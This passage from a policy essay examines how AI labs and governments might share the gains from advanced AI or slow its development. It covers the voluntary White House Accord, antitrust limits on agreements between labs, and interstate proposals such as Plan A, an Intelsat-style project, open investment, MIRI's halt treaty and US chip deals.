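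The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems
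- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, though the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. The accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Trump called it "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing.

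Audits could still make development safer. Gan considers a case where they make safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs didn't speed up, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would speed up, as they do when they spend more on safety, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a rival may learn nothing from them about how close the leader is to a breakthrough.

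Neither the accord nor the commitments that followed Amodei's essay give followers any income, technology, ownership or votes. A follower that slows down under either still loses the whole prize if the leader wins.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law most restricts the arrangements that would share the most. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

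Paying a follower to leave the race would be especially risky legally. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one bar-exam preparation company had stopped competing with another in Georgia in return for a share of the other's revenue there. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is lawful as a statement of its own intentions, but an agreement to carry it out could closely resemble the one in *Palmer*, particularly if OpenAI received a share of the proceeds.

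Profit pooling could also violate antitrust law. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had fixed prices and pooled their profits, partly because pooling reduced their incentive to compete. A pool between AI labs would be meant to reduce that incentive. Congress responded to the ruling in 1970 by exempting some joint arrangements between newspapers, and it could do the same for AI companies.

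Share swaps and mergers fall under the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer takes only a minority stake. The Act also limits when one person can serve on the boards of competing companies, which makes it harder to give a follower a seat on the leader's board.

A joint promise to slow research could also be challenged under antitrust law. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. AI labs could reply that their delay would protect the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a related defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought it would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

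Safety standards face less antitrust risk. Gan notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act places qualifying research ventures and standards work under the rule of reason. He suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. He also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's concern that the regular meetings under the White House Accord could raise antitrust questions.

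| Arrangement | What followers receive | Who could enforce it | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist | Nothing; a follower helps the leader | Perhaps the attorneys general | Low for the promise, high for an agreement to carry it out |
| Windfall Clause | Nothing directly | The other parties to the contract | Probably low, but untested if all labs sign together |
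| Profit pooling | Income | The parties, if it is lawful | High |
| Share swaps | Income and perhaps votes | Shareholders | Depends on the size of the stakes and the control they give |
| Merger | Part of the combined company | Shareholders | High between leading labs |
| One company's pause pledge | Nothing | Usually nobody | Low |
| Joint limit on speed | Nothing, beyond a slower race | The parties, if it is lawful | High without an exemption |
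| White House Accord | Nothing | Nobody | Low for safety standards, higher if the companies discuss pace or prices |

Federal officials may choose not to bring an antitrust case. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But he was praising the competition between "at least five frontier AI labs", which makes the race most dangerous in Gan's model. An administration that values this competition might not tolerate an agreement to end it. State governments and private companies can also sue, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

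*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considers making cooperation easier through new legislation or guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw it. If Congress set a common limit on development speed, the labs wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves. Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law, even if it bars them from agreeing privately on the same limit.

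## Sharing arrangements proposed between states

Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from agreeing to divide the gains from AI or slow its development, but no court can make a great power keep such an agreement. The main proposals deal with this problem in different ways. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the United States and China would slow AI development together and publish their research. Forethought has sketched an international AGI project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed opening the leading AI companies to investors from around the world. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The American government already lets friendly countries buy advanced chips if they accept its conditions.

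| Arrangement | What a follower receives | What it gives up | Who enforces it | If the leader withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Published research, time to catch up, a larger share of computing power | Secret research, safe locations for its new data centres | Each side, by threatening the other's new data centres | The follower must destroy those data centres quickly or face a much faster race |
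| Intelsat-style project | Votes, part-ownership, access | Its own frontier development | The members | Members lose whatever the leader can seize |
| Open Global Investment | Shares, and so income | The price of the shares | The leader's courts | The leader's government can take or dilute the shares |
| MIRI's agreement | A halt by the leader, AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Frontier training and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China | The race resumes |
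| Chip deals | Chips and American expertise | Money, and some freedom to deal with China | The American government, through export licences | Deliveries stop, but the follower may still have the chips |

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story, meant as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, a deal delays superintelligence until 2040, on the assumption that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election in the story, and the new government acts in 2029. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, reports that Plan A's authors give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

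The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate existing ones, then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, puts the expected share of existing chips located at 98.5 percent. It estimates that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage with them. Epoch AI has identified facilities holding only 15 percent of frontier chips, but governments could also demand customer records and use their intelligence services.

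Companies would have to publish their models' architecture, training methods and alignment techniques, partly to help developers in other countries catch up. The models' weights and the data centres that serve customers would stay private. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

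Plan A would also change who has the computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, gives these shares of the world total:

| | Before the deal | Under Plan A in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 45% |

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal. The slowdown fits that description because it limits what the parties may do, but Plan A would also give the follower a large amount of strategic strength. China would go from having a tenth of America's computing power to having more than half.

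### Could China punish an American breach?

To enforce the deal, China and America would each put their new data centres where the other could easily destroy them. China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, according to the scenario quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. Each side's chips would also need regular messages from the other side to keep running. If the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the new data centres and return to roughly their earlier computing power, which they would have kept in "cold storage". This arrangement is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

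Davidson's first worry is that China might have too little time to respond if the United States broke the deal. Plan A pauses progress in software but lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. China would have to notice the breach and destroy the data centres in Mongolia within that time, whereas the response windows in Gan's model of a pause last months.

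China might also choose not to carry out its threat. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China destroyed the American data centres, and the United States retaliated in kind, China's computing power would fall from 57 percent of America's to 10 percent. The United States could also have copied its newest models and algorithms to safety beforehand. If China broke the deal instead, the same exchange would restore much of the American lead. A threat to destroy data centres is therefore less credible against the leader than against the follower.

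China would still have reason to act if it thought an American intelligence explosion would end in disaster or in its own defeat. But it might not act in time if it came to doubt this or deliberated for several days. Davidson adds that destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, because the country that broke the deal could use its chip factories and robots to replace them quickly. The threat would have to cover most of the physical economy. He suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, which would bring back the danger of false alarms.

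He would prefer to start by limiting computing power and letting software improve slowly. A deal that began this way could allow more chips later, whereas governments would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that secret projects can steal software more easily than chips, and that large models with human-readable reasoning may be safer than smaller models without it.

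### Who would decide under Plan A?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on a discussion forum, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of mutual destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, countries ban a practice when a majority, weighted by bargaining power, thinks it is unsafe.

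This gives a follower little protection beyond the strength it already has. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better procedure, and that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present race. That may be true, but governments would probably want to know how they would settle disagreements before making their economies so vulnerable to each other.

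Other countries would have almost no vote. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Yet Plan A would leave them with 45 percent of the world's computing power, and some could become able to start their own intelligence explosion. In Davidson's example, if some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to help stop a European breakout.

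Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would make Plan A attractive to China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones Washington would be most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The Plan A scenario also predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

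They think China would accept because it is losing the race. The forum critique questions whether China sees its position this way, since it leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to achieve AGI. If so, they may see little reason to accept such intrusive inspections. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken the argument that China would agree, but notes that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

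### Votes in a joint project

Forethought's Intelsat-style project would share decision rights and ownership. Its founders would be the United States and allied countries, including some that the chip industry depends on. The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes, but the most important decisions would need wider support. For example, if it held 52 percent of the votes and these decisions required two thirds, it would need the support of members holding about another 15 percent. Other countries could join and share the benefits if they agreed not to develop frontier AI outside the project.

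The allies would have leverage as long as the project needed their equipment and components, much as Intelsat needed foreign ground stations. Members working inside the project could see its progress, and they could protect their votes by keeping some of the data centres in their own countries.

The larger problem is that China, the main follower, isn't among the founders. The project would reduce the number of competing developers among allies, but China would have no vote and could continue to race. If China did join, it would have to accept a permanent American majority and close its own frontier projects.

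*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a more powerful body, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. It would combine joint control of computing power with the threat of mutual sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its decision-making would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put important French and German industries under a common authority after the Second World War. But that community's founding members weren't competing for a technology that might let one of them dominate the others.

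Joint control of a dangerous technology has little historical precedent. *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager, 2024) compares institutions for governing such technologies within and between countries. For powerful technologies with military uses, it finds a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, which combines non-proliferation with norms about use. In the nuclear case, this arrangement left the weapons with the leading states.

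### Shares in the leading companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that private companies continue to develop AGI under government rules, and that people, funds and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them. He argues that this would be more inclusive than a national project and easier to achieve than a new international one, because it builds on existing companies and markets.

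A follower that buys shares at the market price partly insures itself against losing the race, because the shares become far more valuable if the leader wins. The shares are not a gift, since their price already reflects what investors expect the company to earn. A 10 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $100 billion, which a rich state could pay but most poor ones could not.

The stake would have to be very large to stop a race by itself. In the first two-country example, winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and a race harms each side by 1. Suppose the follower owns a fraction s of the leader's winnings. If the leader wins, it gets 10 − 10s and the follower gets 2 + 10s. Winning is then worth 8 − 10s more than losing for both sides. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma only if a quarter of this difference is less than 1, so the follower must own more than 40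 percent. If half the value of winning is security, which the follower cannot get by owning shares, it must own more than 80 percent of the other half.

Smaller stakes could still help alongside other measures. Shareholders can read audited accounts, so payments are easier to verify than progress in a secret laboratory. But owning shares neither commits a follower to slow down nor lets it stop a breakout. Bostrom suggests strengthening legal protections for foreign investors, but these work only while the leader respects the law. Open investment could bring in many countries, although American investment rules already restrict Chinese stakes in sensitive technology companies.

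### A halt with few shares

MIRI's draft would give followers much less of the leader's technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training according to the number of calculations it requires:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
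|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Developers already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit. Some earlier proposals would share development above similar thresholds instead of prohibiting it. Scholefield and colleagues describe one treaty that would let a joint laboratory train models with more than 10²³ calculations but ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Another treaty they describe would reserve training above 10²⁴ for a multinational consortium.

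China would mainly gain restraint by the United States under MIRI's proposed agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would also be one of the two initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, which could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Other states could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused to join might face sanctions.

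Followers would have to accept extensive monitoring of chips and research. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's treaty text allows an international agency to interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, track their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects regulation of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to face severe political obstacles. An agreement that limited only training could therefore leave the leader free to improve its military use of existing AI.

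Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would need to cover nearly every country. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up with both in a couple of years. They believe the two countries together could persuade or pressure almost everyone else to join.

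It is less clear who could restrain the United States or China. The agreement provides for disrupting superintelligence projects if necessary, but using force against either country would risk war. Finke argues that if parties to an agreement can't switch off one another's development, the main consequence for a great power that breaks it is damage to its reputation. Treaty law adds little restraint. The United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

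Plan A calls a complete halt "Plan S" and expresses some sympathy for it, but raises the concern that a halt would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" (as quoted by hardlyworking1) and lead to another dangerous race. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks a halt could succeed. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people working with AIs on alignment to reach wrong answers, but he thinks trying it might convince governments to halt completely.

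### Chips for friendly countries

The nearest existing arrangements are the American deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the agreements combine Gulf money with American technology and expertise to build large data centres. The United States also has a voluntary programme for approving data centre operators abroad in advance to import advanced chips under strict rules.

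These arrangements give the recipients some leverage because the chips are on their territory. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* points out that if the United States broke the agreement, the Gulf states could freeze their payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Seized chips would soon become outdated without new deliveries, however. The United States could also limit or withdraw export licences if it thought the Gulf states had broken the agreement.

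The Gulf deals don't require anyone to slow down. Washington mainly wants the recipients to protect the technology and keep it from China, so the deals are part of the race between the two leading countries. An offer of computing power in return for restraint would have to go to a state that could otherwise compete, and China is the clearest example. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that the Trump administration has accepted more commercial cooperation between American and Chinese AI providers. The administration hasn't made this cooperation conditional on a Chinese slowdown.

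### Where diplomacy stands

In November 2023, the United States and China first agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and their representatives met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

When Xi met President Trump in September 2026, the two governments agreed to further talks on AI but not to a treaty. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, had urged them beforehand to conclude one and said that Xi had recently shown interest in joint governance. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September. China's statement the next day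 called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". By early October, neither side had announced any terms for sharing or slowing AI development. The next exchange is due by November.

China has proposed broader cooperation. In July 2025 it published a global plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Zvi's *The Week in AI Governance* lists points from a plan that calls for openness, international platforms for science and technology, and shared infrastructure. Such cooperation could give poorer countries useful technology and a voice in setting standards, but it wouldn't give them or the United States a veto over China's most advanced AI projects.

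Some American analysts distrust China's interest in agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law forces US companies to comply. If that were China's aim, it would want weak inspections. The United States could test the claim by proposing strict inspections for both countries, but it has not publicly made such an offer.

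American policy still prioritises winning the AI race. According to Davis Polk's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), the government's plan of July 2025 calls for faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership in diplomacy and security. Perry World House reports that the administration has attacked foreign and multinational efforts to coordinate on AI governance, although it still supports some work on cybersecurity and alignment. Four days after announcing the dialogue with China, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Rendall and colleagues quote his promise earlier that month that the United States would continue to lead "China, and all others". They also argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an aggressive American effort to win such a race could start one.

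No government has publicly offered a rival a lasting share of power over advanced AI. The September dialogue offers information, and China's proposals offer benefits and some influence over common rules. The Gulf deals put computing power in other countries, but the recipients are American partners and the United States can stop supplying them. The incident channel could still make a later agreement easier to keep, because if one country's AI accidentally caused damage abroad, its government could explain the accident before the other mistook it for a breakout.
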